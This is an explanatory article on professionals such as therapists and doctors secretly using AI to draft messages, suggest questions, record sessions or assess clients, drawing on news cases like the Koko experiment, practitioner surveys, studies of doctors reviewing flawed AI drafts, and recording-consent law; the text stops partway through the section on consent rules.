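# Undisclosed AI use between professionals and their clients, and the rules for telling them

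## What is undisclosed AI mediation between a professional and a client?

Undisclosed AI mediation is a professional's use of artificial intelligence (AI) to write, shape, record or interpret communication with a client without telling the client. The client may be a doctor's patient, a person in therapy, a lawyer's client, a student, or the parent of a pupil. In *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI*, Al-Sibai describes a therapist who fed what his client was saying into the chatbot ChatGPT. The term applies to existing relationships, which the client believes to be between two people. It does not cover people who consult a chatbot by themselves about an illness or a contract, because they know what they are talking to and no professional is responsible for the answers.

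### AI-mediated communication

The wider idea comes from communication research. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines its subject as mediated communication between people in which a computational agent works on behalf of a communicator by modifying, augmenting or generating messages. A computational agent is a program that takes in information and acts to get the best expected result. It may draw on the message it is answering, earlier correspondence or personal data. The definition does not depend on how the program reasons, so it covered autocorrect and Gmail's ready-made replies in 2020 and now covers chatbots that write whole letters.

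Earlier research on email, texting and video calls treated the technology as only carrying messages. The sender decided what to say and how to come across, and the receiver took that for granted. AI changes the sender's role, but the receiver may still believe that the sender made those decisions. Hancock and colleagues observed that AI involvement commonly went undisclosed, and that the receiver presumably assumed the sender had produced the message.

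The definition excludes assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which don't represent another person, and the algorithms that rank a news feed or filter email. Applied to a clinic, it covers a telephone bot that answers in the doctor's name but not one that answers as itself.

The definition covers many kinds of AI use. AI may correct a spelling or write the entire message. It may offer options for a person to choose from, or run a conversation with little supervision. It may work live or between messages, in text, audio or video, and developers may tune it towards a particular goal, such as making the sender seem trustworthy. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) used a four-step scale for the amount of help: no AI, AI for ideas or checking only, an AI draft that the teacher edits or reviews, and substantial or near-final assistance.

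Few people would want to be told about every level of software help. Hancock and colleagues thought it absurd to require a notice that a message was autocorrected, while a label on a machine translation helps the reader attribute odd phrasing to the software rather than the writer. They drew no general line between the two. For professional work, a sensible place to look for one is the point where the client would take wording or judgment as the professional's own when much of it came from software.

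### Four points of entry

A professional can use AI when drafting a message, holding a live conversation, making a record, or assessing the client's work or case.

**Drafting a message.** The professional gives the software the client's message, or a few instructions, and receives text to edit or send unchanged. Suppose a patient writes through her clinic's website that a new blood-pressure tablet makes her dizzy. Software drafts a three-paragraph reply that begins with a line of sympathy. Her doctor corrects the dose and sends the reply under the doctor's own name. Such a reply is a portal draft, after the patient portal, the website where patients and clinics exchange messages. The tools have advanced quickly. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) contrasts the early "smart reply" systems, which offered short responses, with language models that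 write longer messages and adapt as the conversation develops.

**Suggesting what to say.** The software follows a conversation and suggests what the professional could say next. For example, a lawyer is on a video call with a woman who has just lost her job. A panel that only he can see suggests asking whether she signed anything on her last day, and he asks. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) examine a similar practice, AI-guided communication, in which people ask AI how to handle a situation (whether to apologise after an argument, for instance) and then choose their own words. They distinguish it from AI-mediated communication because the person keeps control of the message. They studied private life, where that control may matter a good deal, but it matters less with a lawyer or a therapist, whose sense of what to ask next is a large part of the service.

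**Recording and summarising.** An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and writes the clinical note from the recording. Similar tools take minutes of legal and school meetings. Suppose a man tells his counsellor that he hasn't had a drink this week. In the note, which the counsellor skims between appointments, this becomes "does not drink". The error is in the client's record rather than in a message sent to him, and the next clinician to open his file will read something he never said.

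**Assessing the client's work or case.** A teacher pastes a pupil's essay and the marking criteria into a chatbot, then copies the mark and comments it produces onto the essay. A doctor who asks a chatbot for likely diagnoses, or a lawyer who asks it how strong a claim is, delegates a similar judgment. Farooq and colleagues count feedback on students' work as AI-mediated communication that is partly institutional, because the teacher speaks for the school and is accountable for the assessment.

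AI can change what the client receives, through drafting and live suggestion, and what the professional takes in, through recording and assessment. Hancock and colleagues' definition centers on messages that AI alters for a sender, though they also allowed for AI that serves the receiver and expected more of it. A clinical note that the patient never reads doesn't fit that definition well, so undisclosed AI mediation has to include recording and interpreting as well as writing.

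Different points of entry also lead to different mistakes. According to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), a system that composes affects the wording, under conditions that the sender never inspects. A system that summarises leaves the speaker's wording intact but removes resources for grounding, the back-and-forth by which two people check that they have understood each other. A study that measured only whether both parties were satisfied would score the two failures alike. Better writing does not fix the loss of grounding. A tool can cause fewer misunderstandings while people catch a smaller share of those that remain, and many measures would still show an improvement. Many products combine functions, so one recording may yield both a note for the file and a follow-up letter to the patient, and an error in the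 note can carry over into the letter.

### Why the text passes as the professional's own

Current tools of all these kinds usually contain a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from enormous quantities of text. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the model continues the text a user gives it, called the prompt. The model calculates probabilities for the possible next words, adds one of the most likely to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) During training, the model predicts the word after, for example, "Mary had a little", and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "lamb" more probable. A model with only this training does not reliably follow instructions.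 Developers therefore train it further, in part by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising others, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains.

That process need not leave a visible mark on the page. A model that has seen enough examples of a style can write new text in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of English Romantic poetry, and a clinic's reassuring letter is also a style. If the prompt includes the patient's message, her list of medicines and two of the doctor's earlier letters, the model's reply will probably mention her dizziness and sound something like the doctor. The patient then receives it from the usual account, with the usual signature, and has no voice or face to compare it with.

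In written exchanges, people rely heavily on wording and style to judge the other person. Hancock and colleagues described two ways AI might affect this habit. Once readers understand that software alters style, they may stop treating it as evidence about the sender. Or they may continue to hold the sender responsible for everything, as readers did with spelling mistakes after spellcheckers arrived. In the second case, the client attributes both the sympathy and the errors in a message to the professional.

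### Why clients depend on professionals

Clients tell professionals things that few other people know, such as symptoms, debts, an affair or a child's trouble at school. Wan and Hwang distinguish formal relationships, which have set roles and little personal sharing, from informal ones such as friendship and family, which have a great deal of it. The relationship between client and professional has features of both. Its roles are as fixed as those of a workplace, but clients can confide more deeply than friends do, and professionals share almost nothing personal in return. Software that helps with the professional's side of the exchange usually needs some of what the client confided, so AI use raises questions about confidentiality as well as about who wrote the words.

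Clients also have difficulty judging the services they receive, which economists call credence goods. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) write that the expert can typically see what the consumer needs before the service, while the consumer cannot, and that the consumer often still cannot verify the type or quality of what they paid for afterwards. Bester and Dahm, in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, give medical and legal advice as classic examples. They add that even consumers who know which service they received often do not know whether a cheaper one would have been enough, which makes opportunism possible.

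A person reading a lawyer's letter can check its tone and spelling, but mostly cannot tell whether its argument is the best one available or whether the lawyer thought about it for an hour or a minute. Length and polish used to be a rough sign of care, but a language model can produce both with almost no effort from the writer. Clients also may not see when AI has helped them. If software reminds a doctor of a drug interaction she had forgotten, her patient will not know.

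Clients also rely on a particular person. Some choose and pay their professional, while a pupil gets whichever teacher the school provides, but in both cases the training, the duties and the knowledge of the client belong to that individual. Hancock and colleagues suggested that people might accept AI in business dealings, where they expect others to present themselves strategically, but find it deceptive in intimate exchanges, where they expect authenticity. Professional services have elements of both. A client may care little who first drafted a standard clause in a lease but care very much who thought of the question her therapist asked about her mother. Hancock and colleagues also note that the effort people put into a relationship helps to sustain it, and they ask whether an expression of intimacy or gratitude loses value when AI has a part in it. That question matters most in work where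 personal attention is itself the service.

### Disclosure, informed consent and detection

Disclosure means telling the client that the professional uses AI. It is proactive when the professional tells the client without being asked, and passive when the professional tells only clients who ask. Passive disclosure does little for clients who have no reason to suspect AI use. Disclosures also vary in detail. Hancock and colleagues ask whether it is enough to reveal that AI is present, or whether people should also learn what the system aims to achieve. People may also read more into a disclosure than it says. Participants in the interviews by Farooq and colleagues took disclosure as a statement about whether the teacher had reviewed the work.

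Informed consent is the client's agreement, given after learning what the AI does, what its risks are and what the alternatives are. It requires disclosure, but a client can be told about the AI without agreeing to its use. For example, a clinic may post a notice in its waiting room saying that it records visits with AI. Patients who read the notice and walk past have received a disclosure, but they have not given consent.

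Detection means discovering AI use without being told by the professional. A client may notice a strange phrase, see the professional's screen, or run a letter through an AI detector, which is software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Even a correct detection is a poor substitute for disclosure, because it comes too late for the client to refuse and doesn't tell her where her information went or whether anyone checked the result. An incorrect detection casts suspicion on a professional who wrote the text without AI.

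Legal texts also use "disclosure" in a second sense, which is nearly the reverse of the first. The US health privacy law HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act) protects health information that could be linked to a person. eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*, part of the rules under that law, defines disclosure as releasing, transferring or giving access to information outside the entity that holds it. The word does not imply wrongdoing there, and the same rules treat disclosure to an outside company that does legal or accounting work for a hospital as ordinary. Laws on AI transparency use the word to mean telling people about the AI. For example, a 2018 Californian proposal, which Hancock and colleagues discuss, required anyone who used a social bot to communicate with people online to disclose that the bot was not a natural person.

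"Disclosure" can mean passing a client's information to an outsider, as it does in HIPAA, or telling the client that AI is being used. A therapist who pastes session notes into a consumer chatbot (a general AI service with public terms of use and no contract to protect client information) without telling her client has disclosed the notes to the company but disclosed nothing to the client. A colleague who runs similar software entirely on her own computer, and tells each client so, has disclosed her AI use without disclosing client information to a company. "Release of information" is a clearer name for the first meaning, and it leaves "disclosure" free to mean telling the client. The difference matters when reading clinic forms, because a promise of "no disclosure without your written permission" concerns who may receive the client's records, and a therapist could keep it without ever mentioning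 AI.

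## What happened when therapists used AI without telling their clients?

The best-known cases come from Laurie Clarke's September 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, *Therapists are secretly using ChatGPT. Clients are triggered.* Her interviewees included Declan, a 31-year-old from Los Angeles. His therapist is the one Al-Sibai described, who fed a client's words into ChatGPT.

### Declan's therapist

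Declan discovered that his therapist was using ChatGPT during an online session. The connection was poor, so Declan suggested that they both turn off their cameras. The therapist accidentally shared his screen instead, and Declan watched him type Declan's remarks into ChatGPT, then summarise the answers or pick from them.

Declan was too shocked to object. For the rest of the session he read ChatGPT's analysis as it appeared and offered parts of it as his own thoughts. After reading that his thinking might be too black and white, he said that perhaps it was, and the therapist agreed. By his own account, Declan was an ideal patient that day. The therapist seems to have taken this for progress, although he was learning very little about Declan.

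At their next session, Declan told the therapist what he had seen. The therapist cried and explained that he had felt they'd hit a wall and had begun looking elsewhere for answers. Declan compared the meeting to an awkward breakup and said the therapist still charged him for it.

### Emails and messages

Hope, a 25-year-old on the US east coast, messaged her therapist to say that her dog had died. The reply was kind, but above it the therapist had left a line from the chatbot introducing a "more human, heartfelt version" of the text. Hope was confused at first and then felt betrayed. She had gone to therapy partly because she had trouble trusting people, and she told Clarke that the message damaged her trust in the therapist. When Hope asked about it, the therapist apologised and said that she had never had a pet and had wanted help finding the right words.

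Clarke's own therapist used AI too. Clarke had emailed her about something sensitive and received an unusually long and polished reply. The length pleased her because it suggested that the therapist had thought about each point. Then she noticed that the reply had a new font and American-style dashes, though both women are British, and that it answered her email line by line. When Clarke asked, the therapist confirmed that she had used AI and said she dictated her longer emails with it. Clarke still couldn't tell how much of the sentiment was the therapist's, and she suspected that the therapist had put her entire email into ChatGPT.

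All three clients found out through a mistake or an odd style, and none of the therapists had raised the subject first. If a therapist deletes the leftover line and fixes the font, the client has nothing to notice, so these cases can't show how common the practice is. They may also overstate how badly clients take it, since people who weren't bothered by a strange email had little reason to talk to a reporter.

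### A session recorded before the client had agreed

In NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* (May 2026), Molly Quinn, a 31-year-old librarian in Fayetteville, Arkansas, recalled that her therapist of two years had raised the idea of using an AI note-taking tool. Quinn neither agreed nor refused, but asked for time to research the tool because she wanted to know whether her words would stay on a local device or go to the cloud.

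Halfway through the session, Quinn noticed that the therapist had stopped taking notes by hand and had propped up her iPad, and she realised that the tool was recording. She froze for a moment, then went on talking. She began to feel sick about it only after she left, and she cancelled her next appointment. The therapist offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn felt that the trust was gone. By January she had found a new therapist, and she said from the start that she did not want AI in her sessions.

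Quinn received a disclosure of sorts, but it didn't help her because the therapist started recording while she was still deciding. She stayed in therapy. She objected to one therapist's conduct and to technology companies hearing her sessions.

### The Koko experiment

An earlier dispute involved volunteers rather than therapists. Koko is a free online service where people ask for emotional support and other users reply. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had tried using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT, to help with the replies. Upcarta's copy of his thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, puts the number of messages at about 30,000. Helpers could ask "Koko Bot" for a draft, which Morris told Gizmodo they could then edit, send or reject.

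Morris reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. He also reported that the support stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write the messages. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*, he attributed this to simulated empathy feeling "weird".

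The thread drew more than eight million views and much anger. Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko had given 4,000 people AI-written counselling without informing them first. Morris called the row a misunderstanding. He told Gizmodo that Koko explained the feature when people signed up and that each AI-assisted reply carried the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist noted on *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) that it had changed the article after he clarified the details.

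The dispute continued despite the label because, as *ChatGPT used by mental health technology application in an AI experiment* (2023) points out, recipients saw the name "Koko Bot" with no explanation of what it was. Morris also held that the experiment was exempt from the rules on informed consent. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports his view that users had known and consented, but that neither was necessary because they had accepted the standard user agreement. The experts it cites disagreed and thought it unethical to give people seeking mental health support AI-generated answers without their consent.

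A label on a finished message is a weak basis for consent, because recipients see it too late to refuse. It also makes Morris's results hard to interpret. If recipients understood the label, they already knew about the AI when they gave the high ratings, so something else must explain the later disappointment. If they did not understand it, the critics were right that Koko had not really informed them.

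### How many therapists use AI?

About half of therapists use AI in their work, according to several surveys with quite different samples. The American Psychological Association's Practitioner Pulse Survey covered more than 1,700 psychologists in September 2025. Of these, 56 percent had used AI tools in their work during the past year, up from 29 percent in 2024, and 29 percent used them at least monthly, according to heise online's *AI in psychotherapy*. The survey sampled only doctoral-level psychologists with an active licence in at least one US state, PsyPost's *Survey reveals rapid adoption of AI tools in mental health care* reports, so it left out most counsellors and social workers.

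Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent survey in *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*. They questioned 766 professionals in 30 countries between January and March 2026 and found that 54.6 percent had deliberately used generative AI in their psychotherapy practice at least once. Of those users, 84.7 percent had used ChatGPT. The researchers recruited through professional associations, mailing lists and personal contacts, and just over half of the respondents worked in Germany, so the result is not an estimate for therapists worldwide.

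It's Complicated, a Berlin-based therapy platform, surveyed 300 therapists and 324 clients and therapy seekers across Europe for its 2026 report. *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the therapists had heard at least one client talk about using AI for mental health, up from 65 percent a year earlier. In the platform's previous, much smaller survey, 51.2 percent of 80 therapists in private practice had experimented with AI themselves (It's Complicated, 2025).

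Psychiatrists appear to use AI less. The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026) found that most of its more than 2,000 respondents do not use AI in their practice. By contrast, Berries' *The 2026 State of AI in Mental Health Practice Report* (2026) reports that 79.3 percent of 343 clinicians use it. Berries sells an AI note-taking tool to therapists, so its figure is better read as marketing.

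### Office work and treatment

Most reported use is for paperwork and writing. In WBHM's *Psychologists are increasingly using — and worrying about — AI tools, poll finds*, Vaile Wright, who directs the American Psychological Association's work on health care innovation, lists emails, homework assignments, reports and documentation as uses. One psychologist in that story uses AI to make templates for letters to schools and paediatricians, and edits each letter herself. Among psychiatrists, the leading uses were note-taking (26 percent) and administrative tasks (16 percent), though the American Psychiatric Association's later infographic, *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), gives 20 and 12 percent.

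Use in treatment is harder to measure because surveys define it differently. In the American psychologists' survey, only 8 percent of AI users had used it to support a diagnosis, and 5 percent had used it for chatbots that talk to patients. Blease and colleagues included "treatment planning" as an answer, and 41.9 percent of AI users chose it, or about 23 percent of everyone surveyed. It was the most common use, followed by administrative tasks at 41.4 percent and educational materials for clients at 39.7 percent. ICT&Health's *Half of psychotherapists use chatbots not built for therapy* reports that more than 30 percent had used AI for reflective practice or supervision, in which therapists examine how they are handling a case. A therapist who asks ChatGPT how to proceed with a client would probably choose "treatment planning" rather than "diagnosis", so the two surveys may be describing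 similar behavior.

The administrative category also includes messages that clients would not consider administrative. Wright's list includes emails, and Clarke's therapist had used AI to write one. Hope's condolence message would fit there too. Blease and colleagues had an option for communication with colleagues but none for messages to clients, and they report no question about whether clients knew. The surveys therefore give a fair idea of how many therapists use AI, but very little information about how many conceal it.

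### Note-taking products and what clients hear about them

Several companies now sell ambient scribes designed for therapy. NPR names Berries, SimplePractice and Blueprint, and says these tools usually cost $19 to $99 a month, which a therapist working alone can afford. Therapists using Berries can edit the drafted note, discard it or save it to the client's record.

Tal Salman, a co-chief executive of Berries, told NPR that the company deletes the audio immediately after processing it in real time, keeps transcripts on HIPAA-compliant US servers, and does not train its AI on therapy sessions. A client could reasonably want to know all of this, but the therapist decides whether to tell them. Kym Tolson, a therapist who uses Berries and consults for the company, says she explains the recording in detail before it begins and makes clear that clients may decline, whereas Quinn's therapist only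 mentioned the tool before turning it on.

Some therapists bury the explanation of their AI use in paperwork. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told NPR that people scroll past consent forms without reading them or feel pressure to sign, and that anyone recording a conversation should say so aloud. Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist in New York, worries that clients who know something else is listening may hold back. She also notes that a court can subpoena a client's record, including any errors the therapist missed. Tolson, who likes the product, acknowledges that it sometimes invents things and says she checks every note.

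### Why therapists use AI, and why they keep quiet

Therapists usually use AI to save time. Tolson says her documentation takes about two minutes per client, down from 15 to 20, though her work for Berries gives her an interest in saying so. Psychologists who use AI save an average of 3.89 hours a week on administration, according to the National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence Use in Psychological Practice* (2025), a survey of 528 people, most of them licensed psychologists. In the same survey, 13.3 percent of active users said they had entered protected health information into an AI tool.

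Other reasons concern the therapy itself. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) analyses written comments from 354 of the 766 professionals surveyed. Several said that an ambient scribe let them pay attention to the client instead of a notepad. A smaller group used AI to think through a case, after removing identifying details. Declan's therapist similarly wanted help because he felt stuck, but he put Declan's words into the chatbot while Declan was still speaking.

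There is much less evidence on why therapists don't tell their clients. The therapists in Clarke's article explained why they had used AI, but not why they hadn't disclosed it. In the written comments, several respondents considered AI acceptable for drafting messages or making materials as long as nothing identified the client, while many felt that recording a session was far more serious and needed the client's explicit consent. A therapist who thinks this way may regard a ChatGPT draft as ordinary office help and never consider whether a client would want to know.

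Lack of guidance is probably one reason therapists don't tell clients. In the survey, 81.1 percent of respondents had received no professional training on AI, and only 18.1 percent said an institution had encouraged them to use it. Commenters complained that their professional associations had not told them what was proper. Therapists may also be embarrassed, particularly if they have asked software how to sound sympathetic, or afraid that the client will leave. Neither survey paper tested these explanations.

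### Complaints and discipline

There are no publicly known cases from 2025 or 2026 of a licensing board disciplining a therapist for hiding AI use from a client, or of anyone complaining to a board about it. Declan, Hope, Clarke and Quinn each raised the AI use with their therapist or left.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that boards find the practice acceptable. Boards depend heavily on complaints, many of which never become public, and a client who does not know about the AI cannot complain about it. Clients who find out may be unsure which rule the therapist broke, since specific laws such as the one Illinois passed in 2025 are recent. A client in Quinn's position has the clearest grievance, because she can point to a recording she had not agreed to.

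## What are patients told when AI drafts a doctor's messages or records a visit?

Hospitals and large medical groups tend to buy one AI tool for all their staff and build it into the record system, so a doctor's employer often decides what patients are told about it. Therapists in private practice, by contrast, mostly choose their own tools. Some AI tools draft the messages doctors send through patient portals, and hospitals disagree about whether to tell patients. Others, called ambient scribes, record the visit, and in some US states it is illegal for a doctor to record a patient without permission.

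### How a portal draft reaches the patient

Much of the American experience with AI-drafted messages to patients comes from MyChart, the patient portal made by the medical records company Epic. In 2023, Epic chose UC San Diego Health as one of the first health systems to try drafts written by the language model GPT-4, according to UC San Diego's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot*.

When a patient sends a message, perhaps about a swollen ankle, the record system passes it to a language model with standing instructions and information from her chart. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* that the data available to the model at Stanford Health Care include the patient's name, the department, the last clinical note and the earlier messages in the conversation. The draft then appears with her message in the clinic's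 inbox. A clinician can edit and send it, or ignore it and write a reply from scratch, as Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. Either way, the patient receives a message under the clinician's name.

The person answering a patient's message may be a nurse, a pharmacist or a medical assistant, and staff don't use every draft the model writes. In one early trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff used 12 percent of the model's 21,323 drafts. The other patients got replies that a person had written, although a model had already processed their messages and parts of their charts. If only AI-drafted replies were labeled, these patients would not learn that AI had been used.

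### Which hospitals label their messages?

In September 2024, about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using the MyChart tool, according to The New York Times' *That message from your doctor?* (2024). Officials at several of these systems acknowledged not telling patients about it. MHA Online's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors* names three: NYU Langone in New York, the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and clinics in Madison, and Stanford Health Care. Their policies may have changed since.

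UC San Diego Health tells patients when a clinician has used an AI draft. The message includes the words "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the clinician's name. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?* reports that the committee responsible for AI there debated whether to label these messages at all, since doctors already use other shortcuts when they write and a mention of AI might worry patients. The committee chose the label partly because an AI-assisted reply may not sound like the doctor's usual messages, and a patient who notices could start to doubt that the doctor wrote any of them.

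The label is proactive disclosure, but it doesn't show which part of the message came from the model. Like Koko's label, it also comes too late for the patient to refuse the use of AI. And it describes every message as "edited", which would be untrue of a draft that a doctor sent unchanged.

Other hospitals rely on general notices. UI Health's *Automatically Generated Messages in MyChart*, a web page from the University of Illinois system, says that UI Health is exploring AI tools "in a safe and controlled manner" and invites questions. A patient has to find the page and then guess whether it applies to the message she received.

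Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale (2025), in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications*, write that hundreds of institutions have adopted the AI drafting tool since UC San Diego Health did, without clear guidelines on telling patients. The three authors, who work there, want professional organisations to write national guidelines. California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on some AI-generated messages to patients, but exempts those that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed.

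### Patients' trust as a reason to tell, or not to

The San Diego paper argues that hiding AI use could damage patients' trust. Doctors may also fear that disclosing it will damage trust, and a Duke survey gives this fear some support. Patients in the survey were slightly less satisfied with a reply when they learned that AI had helped write it.

For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians. They showed each one a mock-up of a record system in which AI recommended drugs and doses, and asked how the physician would use it to treat a hospital patient. All 19 stressed that it was important to keep patients' trust. One (M1) did not want patients to know that AI had helped with a decision, because it might advertise that M1 was "no better than the computer I sit in front of".

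Mansi and colleagues conclude that a sincere wish to protect the relationship can lead a physician to obscure the tool. M1 is one physician reacting to an imaginary product, so this doesn't show how many doctors hide AI use, but it does provide a motive, which the therapists in Clarke's article never gave. M1's worry is also about judgment rather than wording. A patient who learns that AI helped choose her medicine may wonder why she needs the doctor, whereas learning that AI polished a message may only make her think less of the message.

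The physicians were certain that they would be blamed for the tool's mistakes. One said that if it missed something important, the physician and not the developer would have killed the patient. Another said the physician's licence was "on the line, not the AI's". Doctors who feel this responsible for the result may see little reason to tell patients that AI helped produce it.

### Does a doctor's review catch the errors?

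Hospitals defend AI-drafted portal messages mainly by saying that a clinician checks each one. David McSwain, then chief medical informatics officer at UNC Health in North Carolina, told the Association of American Medical Colleges that a clinician "absolutely has to remain in the loop". A label matters less if the check is thorough, because the advice is then in substance the doctor's own. But the patient is relying on a judgment that nobody made if doctors mostly skim the drafts before sending them.

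Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and their co-workers tested doctors' review of AI drafts in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. As Biro and Ratwani describe in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, they gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from invented patients, each with an AI draft to review. The researchers made sure four of the drafts were flawed. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one understated the urgency of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses to a parent whose child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

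At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in the AI drafts, and the average doctor missed two thirds of them, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor corrected all four, and five noticed the problem with the sick child. Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent the flawed drafts without any edits, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft but left the error in, so an edited message has not necessarily been checked for errors.

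Afterwards, 95 percent of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90 percent trusted them and 75 percent thought they were safe to use. The researchers suspect that the good drafts made the bad ones harder to catch, because people pay less attention to a system that is usually right. They also mention confirmation bias. For example, a doctor who already suspects a stomach bug has little reason to question a draft about stomach bugs.

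The simulation involved only 20 doctors from one region, who knew that no patient would come to harm. Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so there is no way to tell how many would have missed the diabetic child when writing unaided. The lack of a comparison matters less for the misspelt drug and the old vaccine advice, because the drafts introduced those errors.

In trials in working clinics, clinicians could ignore the AI drafts, and mostly did, whereas the 20 doctors in the *npj Digital Medicine* simulation had to start from them. Staff used between 12 and 36 percent of the drafts in the trials that Hu and colleagues collected, nearly all from 2024. In one of those trials, clinicians used only 2.6 percent of the drafts with few or no edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also finds low use in live trials and a near-universal need for edits. These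 results are only partly reassuring. Clinicians throw out drafts that look wrong, but the dangerous drafts in the simulation looked fine, and better models presumably produce more such drafts.

In a later study by Chen and colleagues, a physician reviewed 100 drafts from Stanford's live system and found at least one error in 57 of them, including errors in clinical reasoning in 54. The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers took half of the sample from drafts that an automated checker had flagged. The physician also reviewed the drafts before any clinician had a chance to fix them.

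Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a much larger study, which appeared in July 2026. Sarah Preum, Parker Seegmiller and their co-workers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors at a rural health system, and compared AI drafts with what clinicians wrote. The drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and failed to ask follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require changes in her diet. Her doctor deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant.

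*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) measures how much rewriting a draft would need, not how long the rewriting takes. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the research team, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages, and guessed that a draft is worth having only if the doctor changes less than 30 percent of it. The team also adapted models to individual physicians' writing styles, which improved accuracy by 33 percent and cut editing by 26 percent.

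Both the pregnancy question and the missed ketoacidosis are omissions. A reviewer can spot a wrong dose by reading the draft carefully, but can't find a missing question that way. To catch an omission, the doctor has to work through the patient's message independently and then compare their conclusions with the draft, which takes much of the time the draft was meant to save. Biro and Ratwani suggest that software could highlight critical words such as drug names, which might have helped with the misspelt medicine but not in the child's case.

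Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine ophthalmologists to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts by hand for others, and told the AI what to change for the rest. Instructing the AI took less effort than editing by hand, but it was less precise and introduced errors. The drafts were generally accurate, and the most common edits adapted generic answers to local practice and local patients' expectations. But the researchers saw signs that the doctors relied too heavily on the AI.

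### How an ambient scribe turns a visit into a note

To use an AI scribe, the doctor opens an app on a phone or tablet at the start of the visit. The app records the conversation and sends the audio to servers run by the company that makes it (the vendor). Software there turns the speech into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note arranged under the usual headings. The doctor reviews the draft and adds it to the patient's record. Vendors differ in how soon they delete the recording. Berries, one vendor, says it does so immediately, while a San Diego clinic told one patient that his recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

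Patients may learn about the recording from a form, a sign or the doctor, or they may not be told at all. Those who are told can usually refuse. KFF Health News advises that they can also ask the doctor to pause the recording before discussing something sensitive, such as drug use.

The note's accuracy also matters to patients, because other clinicians will rely on it. In a second simulation, Biro, Ratwani and their team had two physicians, each paired with a researcher playing the patient, read aloud the same 11 scripts of real outpatient visits while two AI scribes listened. The team found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 draft notes, and omissions were more common than invented statements. The physicians needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note.

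Human checking catches many mistakes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites research in which it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined clinicians' changes to drafts from 200 visits. The clinicians mostly corrected substance, such as tests ordered, symptoms and prescriptions, and seldom changed the style.

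Some doctors check an AI scribe's notes far less than others do. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44 percent of the 141 who used a scribe said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of its documentation. About 41 percent corrected nearly everything it produced, but 16 percent corrected a tenth or less. Half of the users considered the errors minor or insignificant. Some also reported more errors when several people were in the room and for patients with complicated histories, who have the most to lose from a bad record.

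AI scribes have now reached mental health clinics in large health systems. In June 2026, mental health professionals at Kaiser, one of the largest American providers, said the tool their employer had introduced to record appointments needed more safeguards, according to CapRadio's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026).

### Whose permission does a recording need?

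American states follow two rules on recording conversations. Under one-party consent, a recording is lawful if one person in the conversation agrees to it, so a doctor can give that consent herself and record a visit without telling the patient. Under all-party consent, everyone in the conversation has to agree, including a husband or carer who has come along.

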